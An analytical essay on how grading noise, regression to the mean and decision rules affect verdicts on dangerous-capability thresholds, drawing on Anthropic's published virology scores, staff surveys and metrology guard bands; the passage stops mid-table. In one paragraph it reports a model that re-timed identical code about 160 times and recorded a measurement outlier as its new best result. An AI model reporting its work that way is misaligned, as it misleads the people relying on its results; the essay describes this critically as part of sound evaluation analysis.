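Now suppose the model, the panel and the score of 72 are the same, but the developer expected the new model to be strong, and the right group has a mean of 68. The expected true score becomes 68 + 0.8 × 4 = 71.2. The chance that the true score is at least 70 rises to 63 percent, and the chance that a second panel's score reaches 70 rises to 59 percent.

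### Which group, and who chooses it

Nothing in the formula determines the right group, and the answer depends heavily on it. The spread of the group matters as well as its average:

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Reliability | Expected true score | Chance the true score is at least 70 | Chance a second panel gives at least 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past models, fairly similar | 50 | 8 | 0.80 | 67.6 | 25% | 33% |
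| Past models, very varied | 50 | 20 | 0.96 | 71.2 | 62% | 58% |
| Models like the new one, loose forecast | 68 | 8 | 0.80 | 71.2 | 63% | 59% |
| Models like the new one, tight forecast | 68 | 4 | 0.50 | 70.0 | 50% | 50% |

If past models' scores varied a lot, a 72 isn't very surprising and there is little reason to discount it. Luck explains more of a 72 when past scores were all close to 50.

A developer that wants to play down a trigger could cite the first row, and a critic could cite the third, both with correct arithmetic. With a standard deviation of 8, the model has probably reached the cutoff if the group mean is above 62, and probably hasn't if it is below.

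I think the critic usually has the better case. A group of past models is suitable only if the new model could just as well have been one of them, but developers build new models to be more capable. A forecast is a better starting point. If the last model's true score was probably about 63 and each new model has typically gained 5 points, the group mean should be 68. The group's standard deviation should reflect how far such forecasts have missed in the past.

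The developer has some freedom in making a forecast too, so it should write down the mean and standard deviation before anyone grades the work. An outsider could also set them, as part of the independent checks that *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* called for.

The developer also should not count evidence twice. If it expected a score of 68 because the model did well on automated tests, the 63 percent already takes those tests into account. The developer can't cite them as separate evidence that the model has reached the cutoff.

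A stronger objection is that a cutoff is useful because it leaves no room for argument. If developers compared the adjusted score with the cutoff, they could explain away almost any close trigger by choosing a weak enough comparison group. Two models with the same score could also get different verdicts because people had expected different results from them. It is better to base the verdict on the unadjusted score and use Kelley's formula to estimate how likely the verdict is to be right. Whether a 25 percent chance of a dangerous capability is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which the formula doesn't measure.

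The formula can also make a score below the cutoff less reassuring. If the forecast was 76 and the panel gives 69, the score doesn't trigger the threshold, but the expected true score is 70.4, so the model has more likely than not reached the cutoff.

### Regrading, retesting and testing a successor

People may describe any second assessment as a repeat of the first, but it could be one of three different things.

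**Regrading** means giving the same answers to new graders, so any change in the score comes from the graders. It is the only kind of repeat that isolates grader noise, and it does so only if the new graders are independent and haven't seen the first marks. The original graders would mostly be as strict or lenient as they were the first time.

The same problem arises with grading software. The Claude Opus 4.8 system card reports that the model succeeded on seven of the ten cases in an automated biology test, while the generally stronger Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on none. Anthropic thinks the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview took. Running the script again on the same answers would repeat the mistake.

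**Retesting** means having the same system do the task again. Its answers will differ, and a trial with volunteers will have different people. The tools, time limits or instructions may also have changed. Scores can change even on a test with no graders. When Anthropic updated the software for a multiple-choice virology test and ran two models on it again, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and all four scores are far above the test's cutoff of 0.221.

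When a successor is tested, the system itself has changed, in addition to everything else that can vary in a retest. The score could go up or down even with perfect marking.

These differences affect how much weight a change in the score deserves. Suppose the score falls from 72 to 66. If two independent panels, each with an error of 4 points, marked the same work, their scores would differ by at least 6 points about 29 percent of the time. If the developer also recruited ten new volunteers, as in the earlier example where the total error was 6.2 points, a gap that large would occur about half the time.

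An error of 6.2 also increases the expected regression, because it lowers the reliability in the group with a mean of 50 from 0.8 to about 0.63. After a score of 72, the developer should expect a retest to give about 64. Using the panel error alone, the developer would expect 67.6 and see an ordinary retest result as a surprising drop.

Lee and Harris make a similar distinction for exams between taking the same exam twice, taking two versions on the same day, and taking two versions on different days. Each design gives a different reliability coefficient, and they warn against treating the coefficients as interchangeable.

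Regression can also hide progress between models. Suppose a model scores 72 when its true score is 67.6, and its successor's true score is 3 points higher. The successor will score 70.6 on average, which looks like a slight decline.

### What a lower second score means

A lower score from a second panel is not enough to show that the first was a mistake. In the example with a group mean of 50, the expected second score after a first score of 72 is 67.6. If the second panel gives exactly 67.6, the expected true score stays at 67.6. The second score only makes that estimate more certain, which lowers the chance that the true score is at least 70 from 25 to 18 percent.

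If the second panel gives 66, the result is a little lower than expected. Both panels were equally good, so the developer should average their scores, which gives 69, and apply the formula to that average, using its smaller error of 2.8. The expected true score is 66.9, and the true score has a 12 percent chance of being at least 70. With a group mean of 68, that chance is 34 percent.

Keeping only the second score would discard half the evidence. A developer has good reason to prefer the later score if the second panel was larger or the first used a faulty rubric, but not merely because it came later. Reassessing a system only after a trigger causes a further problem, because it can correct false alarms but not missed crossings.

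A large enough drop can be evidence of a mistake in one of the assessments. Two independent panels, each with a standard error of 4 points, should differ by more than 11 points only about one time in twenty. If the gap is 20 points, the developer should check for a misread rubric or a clerical mistake before averaging the scores.

### Nine models around a cutoff of 0.80

Anthropic's long-form virology tests are a useful series because the company has given the same two tasks to many models and published the scores. In each task, an AI agent works through an assignment with tools and receives a score from 0 to 1. Anthropic originally used 0.50 as the rule-out cutoff and 0.80 as the rule-in cutoff for the capability level that called for ASL-3 protections. Since April 2026, it has called 0.80 a "benchmark of notable capability".

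The table lists nine models in order of release, from September 2025 to September 2026:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 1 above 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.912 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.90 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.82 | – | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.77 | 0.89 | No |
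| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.802 | 0.872 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | Yes |

(The Opus 4.7 score comes from a comparison in the Mythos 5 card that covers only task 1.)

The result on task 1 changes four times, while task 2 never produces a score near the cutoff. This is because the seven task 1 scores from Opus 4.6 onwards average 0.796, almost exactly at the cutoff, while the task 2 scores in the table average 0.90. Task 2 scores are not more precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.024, compared with about 0.02 for those seven task 1 scores.

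If all seven models had a true score of 0.796 and the test had an error of 2 points, about 42 percent of scores would be above 0.80. Four of the seven scores were above 0.80, so the results are compatible with no real difference between these models on task 1, though they don't prove it.

The flips had no practical effect, because Anthropic applies the relevant protections to its frontier models by default. Anthropic has also described close scores inconsistently. The rule requires a score greater than 0.80, which Opus 5's 0.802 satisfies and Opus 4.6's 0.79 does not. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5's score met the benchmark, but it also placed Opus 4.6's score "at" the cutoff.

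Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.89 in this series is doubtful. The Opus 4.5 card gives Sonnet 4.5's scores as 0.89 and 0.88 and says Opus 4.5 exceeded both, but Opus 4.5's 0.845 is lower than 0.89. Either the 0.89 or the description is wrong. The Opus 4.6 card repeats 0.89 and correctly treats it as the higher score, which is some reason to trust it.

### How the tasks are graded

In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic said it scores end-to-end tasks by how close the output is to a working solution. The Mythos 5 card mentions a rubric that rewards detailed sub-steps. Anthropic classes the virology tasks as automated, but in its accounts of the results it doesn't say whether an AI judge, a fixed program or a person applies the rubric. If an AI judge applies it and Anthropic changed the judge between models, the scores could shift with no change in the answers.

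Each task has two parts, and the total score appears to be the product of the two part scores. On task 1, Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.87, which multiply to its reported total of 0.77. Mythos Preview scored 0.90 on both parts, which multiply to its reported total of 0.81. The task 2 totals also match the products of their part scores.

Multiplying the two part scores makes the total more sensitive to a strict grader. If a grader had scored both of Mythos Preview's parts 0.02 lower, its total would have dropped almost twice as much, from 0.81 to 0.77. On task 2, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both got full marks for the first part, so only grading errors in the second part could have raised their totals.

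### What could have moved the scores

Regression to the mean is one possible reason for the fall after Sonnet 4.5. Its score of 0.89 is the highest of the nine on task 1, so the others would probably be lower even if no model were worse. But luck alone doesn't explain the order very well, because the two highest scores are also the two earliest, which would happen by chance only one time in 36. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, since the pattern was already visible in the scores before it was tested. Still, something other than noise may have changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

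Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's score of 0.77 to its answers, which were usually shorter than Opus 4.7's and often skipped small steps that earn marks. It concluded that the lower score wasn't evidence of "a true regression" in dangerous capability. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't involve grader noise. A new panel using the same rubric would take off the same marks, so the model's true score on this test is lower. Any fault is in what the rubric rewards. High scorers such as Sonnet 4.5 may have gained marks for length, which is worth checking because, if they did, Anthropic's explanation would make their scores less alarming too.

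Reporting the best of several attempts also raises the scores. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the task 1 score is the best of five attempts. Suppose a model's attempts average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 16 percent of single attempts would score above 0.80, but the best of five would do so 58 percent of the time. Anthropic also reported the highest score across several versions of a model saved during training. With three equally good versions and five attempts each, the chance that the highest score is above 0.80 rises to 93 percent.

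Best-of-five scores include luck by design, and repeating the procedure doesn't remove it, because the developer again picks the highest of five attempts. This luck makes the score fall only if the developer later reports a single attempt or an average. Later cards call the result an "end-to-end score" without mentioning five attempts, so a change in method could have lowered some of the later figures. Such a change can't explain the drop from 0.845 to 0.79, since both were best-of-five scores.

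Taking the best score is reasonable if an attacker could also try five times and recognise the best answer. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic preferred the average for a different biology test because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were correct. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48 on that test but scored 0.79 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. An attacker may also be unable to tell which answers are correct in parts of the virology tasks.

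Refusals can only lower a score, so they might explain some of the low results but not the 0.89. Their effect depends on the reporting method. If the model in the example refused one attempt in five and scored zero on those attempts, its average would fall by 15 points, from 0.75 to 0.60. Its best-of-five score would fall by less than one point, because at least one good attempt would nearly always remain. Anthropic found that its automated tests of this kind were prone to refusals with Mythos 5.1, so it took several scores from an earlier version without safety training. It didn't specify whether the 0.81 was one of them.

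Other conditions also changed. While preparing the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic found that tool-use errors had affected some Opus 4.8 results. It fixed the errors and published revised scores, which differed only slightly. Anthropic had reported that the tests were unchanged for Mythos Preview, and it later made only small adjustments to keep the tools working. Those statements make a large change in the tasks unlikely from April 2026 onwards, but they don't cover the earlier fall from 0.845 to 0.79.

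Of these explanations, best-of-five reporting and answer style can most easily account for differences of several points. Grader noise could have just as large an effect, but it can't be measured from the published scores. If Anthropic has kept the answers, it could check this cheaply by mixing all nine models' answers together, removing the names and having several new graders mark them against the same rubric. If the gap between 0.89 and 0.77 shrank substantially, the original grading would account for much of it, but if the gap remained, the cause would have to be in the answers.

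## Whether noise causes more false alarms or more missed crossings

When a panel is as likely to mark too high as too low, false alarms and missed crossings are equally likely for true scores the same distance from the cutoff. With a cutoff of 70 and a panel error of 4, a false alarm at a true score of 68 is exactly as likely as a missed crossing at 72.

In practice, the numbers of models on the two sides of a cutoff are rarely equal. Developers can also turn scores into verdicts in ways that favour one mistake, even if every panel is fair. (Pass-or-fail marking adds its own shift, usually towards the middle of the scale.)

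### Where the models lie

In a population of models whose true scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, a true score of 68 is about three and a half times as common as one of 72. With the same cutoff and panel error, a model at either score has a 31 percent chance of a wrong verdict, so there are about three and a half false alarms for every missed crossing among models two points from the cutoff.

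Across the whole population, noise causes more false alarms than missed crossings. Out of 10,000 models, 62 have a true score at or above the cutoff of 70. The panels catch 44 of these and miss 18, but they also raise 83 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the 127 triggers are false.

The general result depends on the density of true scores, meaning the share of models per point of the scale, and on how steeply it rises or falls at the cutoff:

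excess triggers ≈ −(panel error² / 2) × slope of the true-score density at the cutoff

Excess triggers are the share of models that trigger minus the share that truly reach the cutoff, which equals false alarms minus missed crossings. The formula comes from comparing models a distance d below the cutoff with those the same distance above it. Both groups have the same chance of a wrong verdict, Φ(−d / panel error). If the density is nearly linear close to the cutoff, the lower group is larger by −2d × slope. Excess triggers equal that difference times the chance of a wrong verdict, added up over all distances.

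In the example, the density at 70 falls by about 0.07 percentage points for each point on the scale. Half the squared panel error is 8, so the formula gives an excess of about 0.55 percentage points. The exact figure is 0.65, which differs because the density is curved. Better grading helps a lot because the formula squares the panel error. Halving that error to 2 cuts the formula's estimate to 0.14 percentage points.

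If the mean is 75 instead of 50, the density is still rising at the cutoff of 70, and missed crossings outnumber false alarms. The panels miss crossings by 7.3 percent of all models and raise false alarms for 5.1 percent, so only 71 percent of models trigger, although 73 percent truly reach the cutoff. If the mean is exactly 70, the density is flat at the cutoff and the two mistakes are equally common.

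Both patterns appear in Rudner's estimates for the Maryland reading test. At a cutoff of 490, near the middle of the pupils' range, errors wrongly place 4.9 percent of pupils above the cutoff and 4.7 percent below it. At a cutoff of 580, which only 1.1 percent of pupils truly reach, errors wrongly place 1.1 percent above and 0.4 percent below, so 1.8 percent of pupils score at least 580.

Which error is more common depends on which models a developer tests. A developer that screens many weak models against a high cutoff should expect mostly false alarms. For its newest model, a good forecast may put the true score near or above the cutoff, and missed crossings are then at least as likely as false alarms. A developer with only a few past models can't estimate the slope well enough to correct its verdicts, but it can use the formula to tell which error is more likely.

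### Testing release after release

Developers test repeatedly. Anthropic, for example, ran the same virology tasks on nine models in about a year. If the first trigger permanently commits the developer to stronger safeguards for that model and all its successors, every test before a model truly crosses the threshold is another chance for a false alarm.

Suppose also that the first release has a true score two panel errors below the cutoff, and that each later release gains half a panel error. With a cutoff of 70 and a panel error of 4, the fifth release is the first to reach the cutoff:

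| Release | True score | Chance that its panel produces a trigger | Chance that the first trigger comes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 64 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 66 | 16% | 14% |
| 4 | 68 | 31% | 24% |
| 5 | 70 | 50% | 27% |
| 6 | 72 | 69% | 18% |
| 7 or later | 74 or more | 84% or more | 8% |

The first trigger comes too early 47 percent of the time, at the crossing 27 percent and too late 27 percent (rounded). Early triggers are more common than late ones, even though all the panels are fair, because the developer has four chances to trigger early and any one of them is enough.

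Early triggers are more likely when capability rises in smaller steps between releases. If each release gains a quarter of a panel error, the first trigger comes too early 79 percent of the time. If each gains a whole panel error, the first trigger comes too early 18 percent of the time and too late 41 percent of the time. A developer that ships frequent small upgrades therefore tends to act before its framework requires it, while one that makes large jumps is more likely to act late.

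Requiring two triggers in a row overcorrects. It cuts early triggers to 6 percent, but 81 percent come late. The median delay is two releases, by which time the true score is 74. The developer would do better to hire two panels for every release and average their scores. The first trigger then comes early 31 percent of the time and late 34 percent.

A lasting trigger also keeps a developer from dropping safeguards because of one low score. When Claude Mythos 5 fell back below 0.80 on the first virology task, Anthropic kept treating its models as having reached CB-1, the lower weapons threshold, and described the automated tests as one indicator among several.

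However, a trigger lasts only as long as its threshold. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel weapons. Each time a developer redefines a threshold, the sequence of tests starts again with a new crossing point.

### Combining several scores into one verdict

A developer with several scores for the same model needs a rule for combining them. Suppose five independent panels each score a model, the cutoff is 70 and each panel's error is 4. The table compares a model one panel error below the cutoff with a model one panel error above it:

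| Rule for a trigger | False alarm at a true score of 66 | Missed crossing at a true score of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| A single panel | 16% | 16% |
| Any of the five scores reaches 70 | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority of the five reach 70 | 3% | 3% |
| All five reach 70 | 0.01% | 58% |
| The average of the five reaches 70 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The "any" rule effectively lowers the cutoff, and the "all" rule raises it. Under "any", a model has an even chance of triggering at a true score of about 65.5, which is 1.13 panel errors below the official cutoff. Under "all", it needs about 74.5. Majority voting keeps false alarms and missed crossings in balance but ignores how far each score is from the cutoff, so a panel that gives 69 counts the same as one that gives 50. Averaging uses the actual scores and makes fewer than half as many mistakes in this example.

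Developers use "any" and "all" rules, though not always under those names. The virology trial of Claude Opus 4.5 used an "any" rule with two measurements: either an uplift above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would have been an important signal. If the errors were independent, a model one standard error short on both would have had a 29 percent chance of producing the signal.

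Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass the lower cutoffs on all six short computational biology tasks, and Anthropic described this as surpassing the rule-out threshold. If five out of six would not have counted, this was an "all" rule, which a model exactly at the cutoff on every task would satisfy only 1.6 percent of the time. A model one standard error above every cutoff would satisfy it 35 percent of the time.

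Another of Anthropic's automated biology tests has ten cases, and a model reaches the lower level of concern only if it succeeds on all ten with at least one method. If a model had a 90 percent chance of success on each case, independently of the others, it would reach that level 35 percent of the time.

An "all" rule can make sense when an attacker has to complete every step of a process, because a model that can help with only five of six steps may be of little use. This justifies requiring real ability at every step, but the developer sees only noisy scores. The developer would have to set each cutoff about 1.2 standard errors lower to give a model exactly at the true line on six tasks an even chance of passing them all.

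Shared errors weaken the effect of every rule. Suppose half of each panel's error variance comes from a source all five panels share, such as the same briefing. For the model with a true score of 66, the chance of a false alarm falls from 58 to 41 percent under the "any" rule. It rises from 3 to 11 percent under majority voting and from 1.3 to 10 percent under averaging. If the panels shared all their errors, the chance would be 16 percent under every rule, the same as with a single panel.

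### Reporting the best score

A developer that reports only the best of several scores is using an "any" rule, because the best score reaches the cutoff whenever any of them does. The best of five independent scores is on average 1.16 panel errors above the true score, or 4.7 points if the panel error is 4 points. If the panels share half of their error variance, the average difference falls to 0.82 panel errors.

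Similar arithmetic applies to repeated attempts by the same model, with the spread of its scores in place of the panel error. Anthropic ran each of its automated AI-research tests on Opus 4.6 thirty times and usually reported the highest score. The best of thirty attempts averages about two standard deviations above the mean, so if a model's typical attempt falls two standard deviations short of the cutoff, its best of thirty would still reach the cutoff about half the time. In one forecasting task, Opus 4.6 passed the cutoff in a single trial.

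On a set of 45 hard software-engineering problems, by contrast, Anthropic averaged ten trials. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 problems on average, just short of the 22.5 threshold. If the number solved per trial had a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten trials would average about 24.3, so reporting the best trial would probably have put the model over the threshold.

Anthropic uses the highest scores from different versions of a model and describes this as conservative. The practice protects against faults that only lower scores. While testing Opus 4.6, the company found grading failures and other problems with its test software. It argued that these did not affect the overall picture, partly because it had run many trials and mostly reported the maximum. One good trial is enough to make up for several that failed for technical reasons.

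Reporting a model's best attempt can be reasonable, but not when only the measurement varies. In a session that Anthropic published in its account of Claude Mythos Preview, the model finished a task to make some code run faster, then ran about 160 more experiments in which it mostly timed identical code again. The stable median was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded an outlier of 7.473 as its new best. Reporting the highest of several gradings of one piece of work is the same mistake, because the highest score comes from the most generous panel.

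### Rechecking only the triggers

Suppose a developer accepts every score below the cutoff but asks a second, independent panel to confirm each trigger. For a model one panel error below the cutoff, the chance of a false alarm falls from 16 to 2.5 percent, because both panels would have to be wrong. For a model one panel error above the cutoff, the chance of a missed crossing rises from 16 to 29 percent, because a low score from either panel is now enough to cause one. Requiring both panels to agree on a trigger is an "all" rule with two readings, and it raises the effective cutoff from 70 to about 72.2.

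Averaging the two scores after a trigger creates less imbalance between the two errors than requiring both scores to reach the cutoff. Averaging gives 5 percent false alarms and 19 percent missed crossings. The remaining imbalance comes from the scores that the developer never checked. If the developer hired a second panel for every model and averaged the two scores, both figures would be 8 percent.

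A developer can drift into one-sided checking without intending to avoid triggers. A trigger is burdensome and often surprising, so people naturally ask whether something went wrong, while nobody has a reason to recheck a comfortable result. Regression to the mean makes the habit harder to notice, because the second score will usually be lower than the first, which seems to confirm the developer's suspicion.

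### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. This was the AI R&D-4 threshold in its policy at the time. The model had passed most of the automated tests that might have ruled this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model was more than 50 percent likely to become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools and surrounding software.

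Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

The company went back to the five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes. Some had said, for example, that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. A developer should look into answers like these, because a respondent who has misread the question adds error to the result.

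But the follow-up could only lower the number of yes answers, since Anthropic doesn't report contacting any of the eleven who had said no. Some of them may also have misread the question or been thinking of a harder threshold. If each had a one in ten chance of changing to yes when contacted, the chance that at least one would have changed was 69 percent. Anthropic could have avoided the imbalance by contacting all 16, or by following up on inconsistent answers in both directions, including those of anyone who reported an enormous productivity gain but thought replacement unlikely.

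Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suspected that the follow-up amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes. The independent evaluator METR, which later saw more of the evidence, agrees in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that people may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, but considers this a minor issue. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Mowshowitz's suspicion therefore has little direct support. The arithmetic of a one-sided recheck is the same with or without pressure.

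METR did find an error in the count. One of the five never directly answered the follow-up question, and Anthropic had counted this as a no, explaining that the person "was clearly answering something different". The correct count was fifteen negative answers and one missing answer. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue. Replacing a missing answer with the expected one can also push a count towards the verdict a developer already believes.

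The survey's wording also made a missed crossing more likely, and a larger sample would not have corrected this. The lowest answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent. If all sixteen people had thought the chance was 40 percent, the result would still have been 0 out of 16. METR recommended adding an option below 1 percent or letting people write any percentage. It also noted that the survey's title referred to the safety level at stake, and that the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately, because its own research had found that people are poor at judging how much AI affects their work.

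Mowshowitz thinks the 50 percent line was the wrong one, because even a 10 percent chance that a model has reached the threshold means the developer has failed to rule it out. He also asked how many yes answers would have compelled Anthropic to treat the threshold as reached. The company had set no cutoff in advance, but it said it would expect a model at the threshold to receive many yes answers across most or all areas of its work. By that standard, even the original 5 out of 16 might not have been enough, so the follow-up may have changed the published count without changing the verdict.

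A missed crossing would also have had limited consequences. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Opus 4.6 already had this security. Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone" and prepared the written case anyway, publishing it as the *Sabotage Risk Report* on February 10.

METR eventually agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. But it relied on evidence from outside the company's report, including METR's own tests and the months without credible reports that the model was automating a risky field of research. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

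In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview and published their answers unadjusted. One person thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50 percent chance it would become one within three months. Anthropic wrote that it suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation. Publishing the raw count with this caveat was better than publishing only an adjusted count, because readers could decide how much to discount the answers.

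The company concluded that the answers were consistent with the model not being a replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the useful question was whether they were inconsistent with the model being one. He thought they were consistent with that too, in which case they can't rule it out.

### The burden of evidence

Mowshowitz's objection belongs to a wider argument that verdicts on the highest thresholds lean towards "not crossed". Nobody can ethically test whether a model would help someone build and use a real weapon, so the available evidence covers only parts of the process. A developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to find that a model has crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but needs to identify only one missing or uncertain part to find that it has not. The developer can in good faith call any other evidence suggestive but insufficient.

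This reasoning is a verbal form of an "all" rule. Suppose a threshold requires five abilities, and experts judge each one correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. If a model has all five, the experts have a 41 percent chance of judging at least one to be missing, which causes a missed crossing. If a model lacks exactly one, the chance of a false alarm is only 7 percent, because the experts would have to miss that gap and judge the other four correctly.

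Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 included a round of the crop-disease exercise with three specialist teams and three teams of general biologists. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation, since it suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise. It still concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, though near the border, and listed weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment as the most "disqualifying" limitations.

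Under an "any" rule, the crop exercise might have been enough for a trigger, but it would have been a weak basis for one. If the two kinds of team were equally good, general biologists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead. Equal performance would still be worrying, because the specialists were expected to do better. Six teams are too few to show how large the specialists' advantage was.

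In September, Anthropic gave a similar reason for finding that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2. The model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic can reply that CB-2 covers the whole process from design to deployment, so a model that truly lacks a necessary ability hasn't reached the threshold, however impressive its other results are. This is correct, but the verdict then depends on how reliably experts can establish that the ability is missing, since an apparent weakness may come from the way people used the model. Anthropic expects that better prompting and software could fix some of the problems its experts reported, including invented citations and a tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions. It didn't include the two disqualifying weaknesses among the problems that could be fixed this way, which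 helps its case.

The company also argues that AI models generally do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, so it gives high test scores less weight. If that is true, giving them less weight corrects an error. But the developer has to decide how large the correction should be, and unless it sets a figure in advance, it can increase the correction as scores rise.

For CB-1, the lower threshold, the burden is on showing that a model has not crossed. Anthropic wrote that it would classify Mythos 5 as having the capability by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary", and in its account of Mythos 5.1 it said that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models in the same way. A doubtful result leaves the safeguards on, so noise is more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed crossing. The direction of the bias depends on which verdict the developer adopts when the evidence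 is unclear, and Anthropic has made opposite choices for its two weapons thresholds.

Anthropic's precautions also limit the practical effect of a missed crossing at CB-2. It restricted access to advanced biology capabilities in the general release of Mythos 5 and kept the expanded safeguards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, although it found that none of these models had reached the threshold. The company acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could still have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. The precautions were also voluntary, since the policy did not require them without a trigger at CB-2.

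## Safety margins, undecided zones and the cost of each error

Metrologists, who study measurement, often have to decide whether something is within a legal limit when their instruments aren't exact. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), reprints JCGM 106, metrologists' main guide to this problem. They usually act on a line some distance from the limit and call the gap a guard band. In a capability test, this gap is a safety margin.

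### Guard bands

A guard band can protect people on either side of a limit. In an example from OIML, the speed limit is 100 km/h and a police radar has a standard error of 2 percent. To be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, police issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. This protects drivers from wrongful tickets, but many who were driving at 104 km/h don't get one.

A factory usually wants the opposite protection, against accepting bad items. In another of the guide's examples, a tenth of a machine's resistors are outside their specification, so the manufacturer measures each one and accepts only those slightly inside the limits. Out of 100 resistors, it ships 84, of which one is bad, and rejects 16, of which seven are good. Metrologists call the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk, because the customer often bears the cost. They call the chance of rejecting a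 good item the producer's risk. With the same instrument, changing the acceptance limits to lower one risk raises the other.

In a capability test, missing a crossing is like shipping a bad resistor, and much of the harm falls on the public. A false alarm is like rejecting a good resistor. A developer that mainly wants to avoid missed crossings should therefore treat the threshold as crossed at a score somewhat below the cutoff, while one that wants strong evidence before restricting a model should wait for a score above it, as the police do.

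### A margin for a cutoff of 70

With a cutoff of 70 and a panel error of 4, panels have a 50 percent chance of missing a model whose true score is exactly 70. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the developer has to lower the acting line, the score at which it acts, by 1.645 panel errors, because 5 percent of a normal curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The margin is 1.645 × 4, or 6.6 points, which puts the acting line at 63.4.

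| True score | Correct verdict | Chance of a wrong verdict, acting at 70 | Chance of a wrong verdict, acting at 63.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | No trigger | 0.1% | 9% |
| 62 | No trigger | 2% | 36% |
| 66 | No trigger | 16% | 74% |
| 70 | Trigger | 50% | 5% |
| 74 | Trigger | 16% | 0.4% |

The margin also causes many false alarms. A model with a true score of 66 now triggers 74 percent of the time instead of 16 percent. Even a model at 62, two panel errors below the cutoff, triggers more than a third of the time. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for industrial measurement, defaults to a wider margin of two standard errors, which would put the acting line at 62 and reduce missed crossings at the cutoff to 2.3 percent.

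This kind of margin covers only random scatter. OIML's guide assumes that the people measuring have already corrected all the systematic errors they know about. If a briefing makes the whole panel mark 6 points too low, a model with a true score of 70 will score 64 on average, and the chance of missing it rises from 5 to 44 percent despite the margin.

### The cost rule

The arithmetic does not show that 5 percent is the right figure. Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, call the choice of a decision rule a business decision that involves costs. A developer can work out its own rule from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

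Let p be the probability that the model has truly reached the cutoff, given everything the developer knows. If the developer triggers, it makes a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't, it misses a crossing with probability p. Triggering has the lower expected cost when:

(1 − p) × false-alarm cost ≤ p × missed-crossing cost

Rearranging gives the rule:

trigger when p ≥ false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + missed-crossing cost)

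*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the same rule for deciding whether to approve a manufacturing process.

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should trigger when the probability that a model has reached the cutoff is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The earlier model that scored 72 had a 25 percent chance of having reached the cutoff, so it should trigger. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, triggering has an expected loss of 0.75 and not triggering has an expected loss of 2.25. If the two errors are equally bad, the developer needs a probability of 50 percent, so a 25 percent chance isn't enough. For this model, the two choices have the same expected loss when a missed crossing is three times as bad as a false alarm.

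The rule also gives an acting line, which depends on what the developer expected before the test. The table again assumes a cutoff of 70 and a panel error of 4. The forecast of 68 and the group of past models averaging 50 both have a standard deviation of 8.

| Cost of a missed crossing, in false alarms | Probability needed | Acting line with no forecast | Acting line with a forecast of 68 | Acting line for a group averaging 50 |
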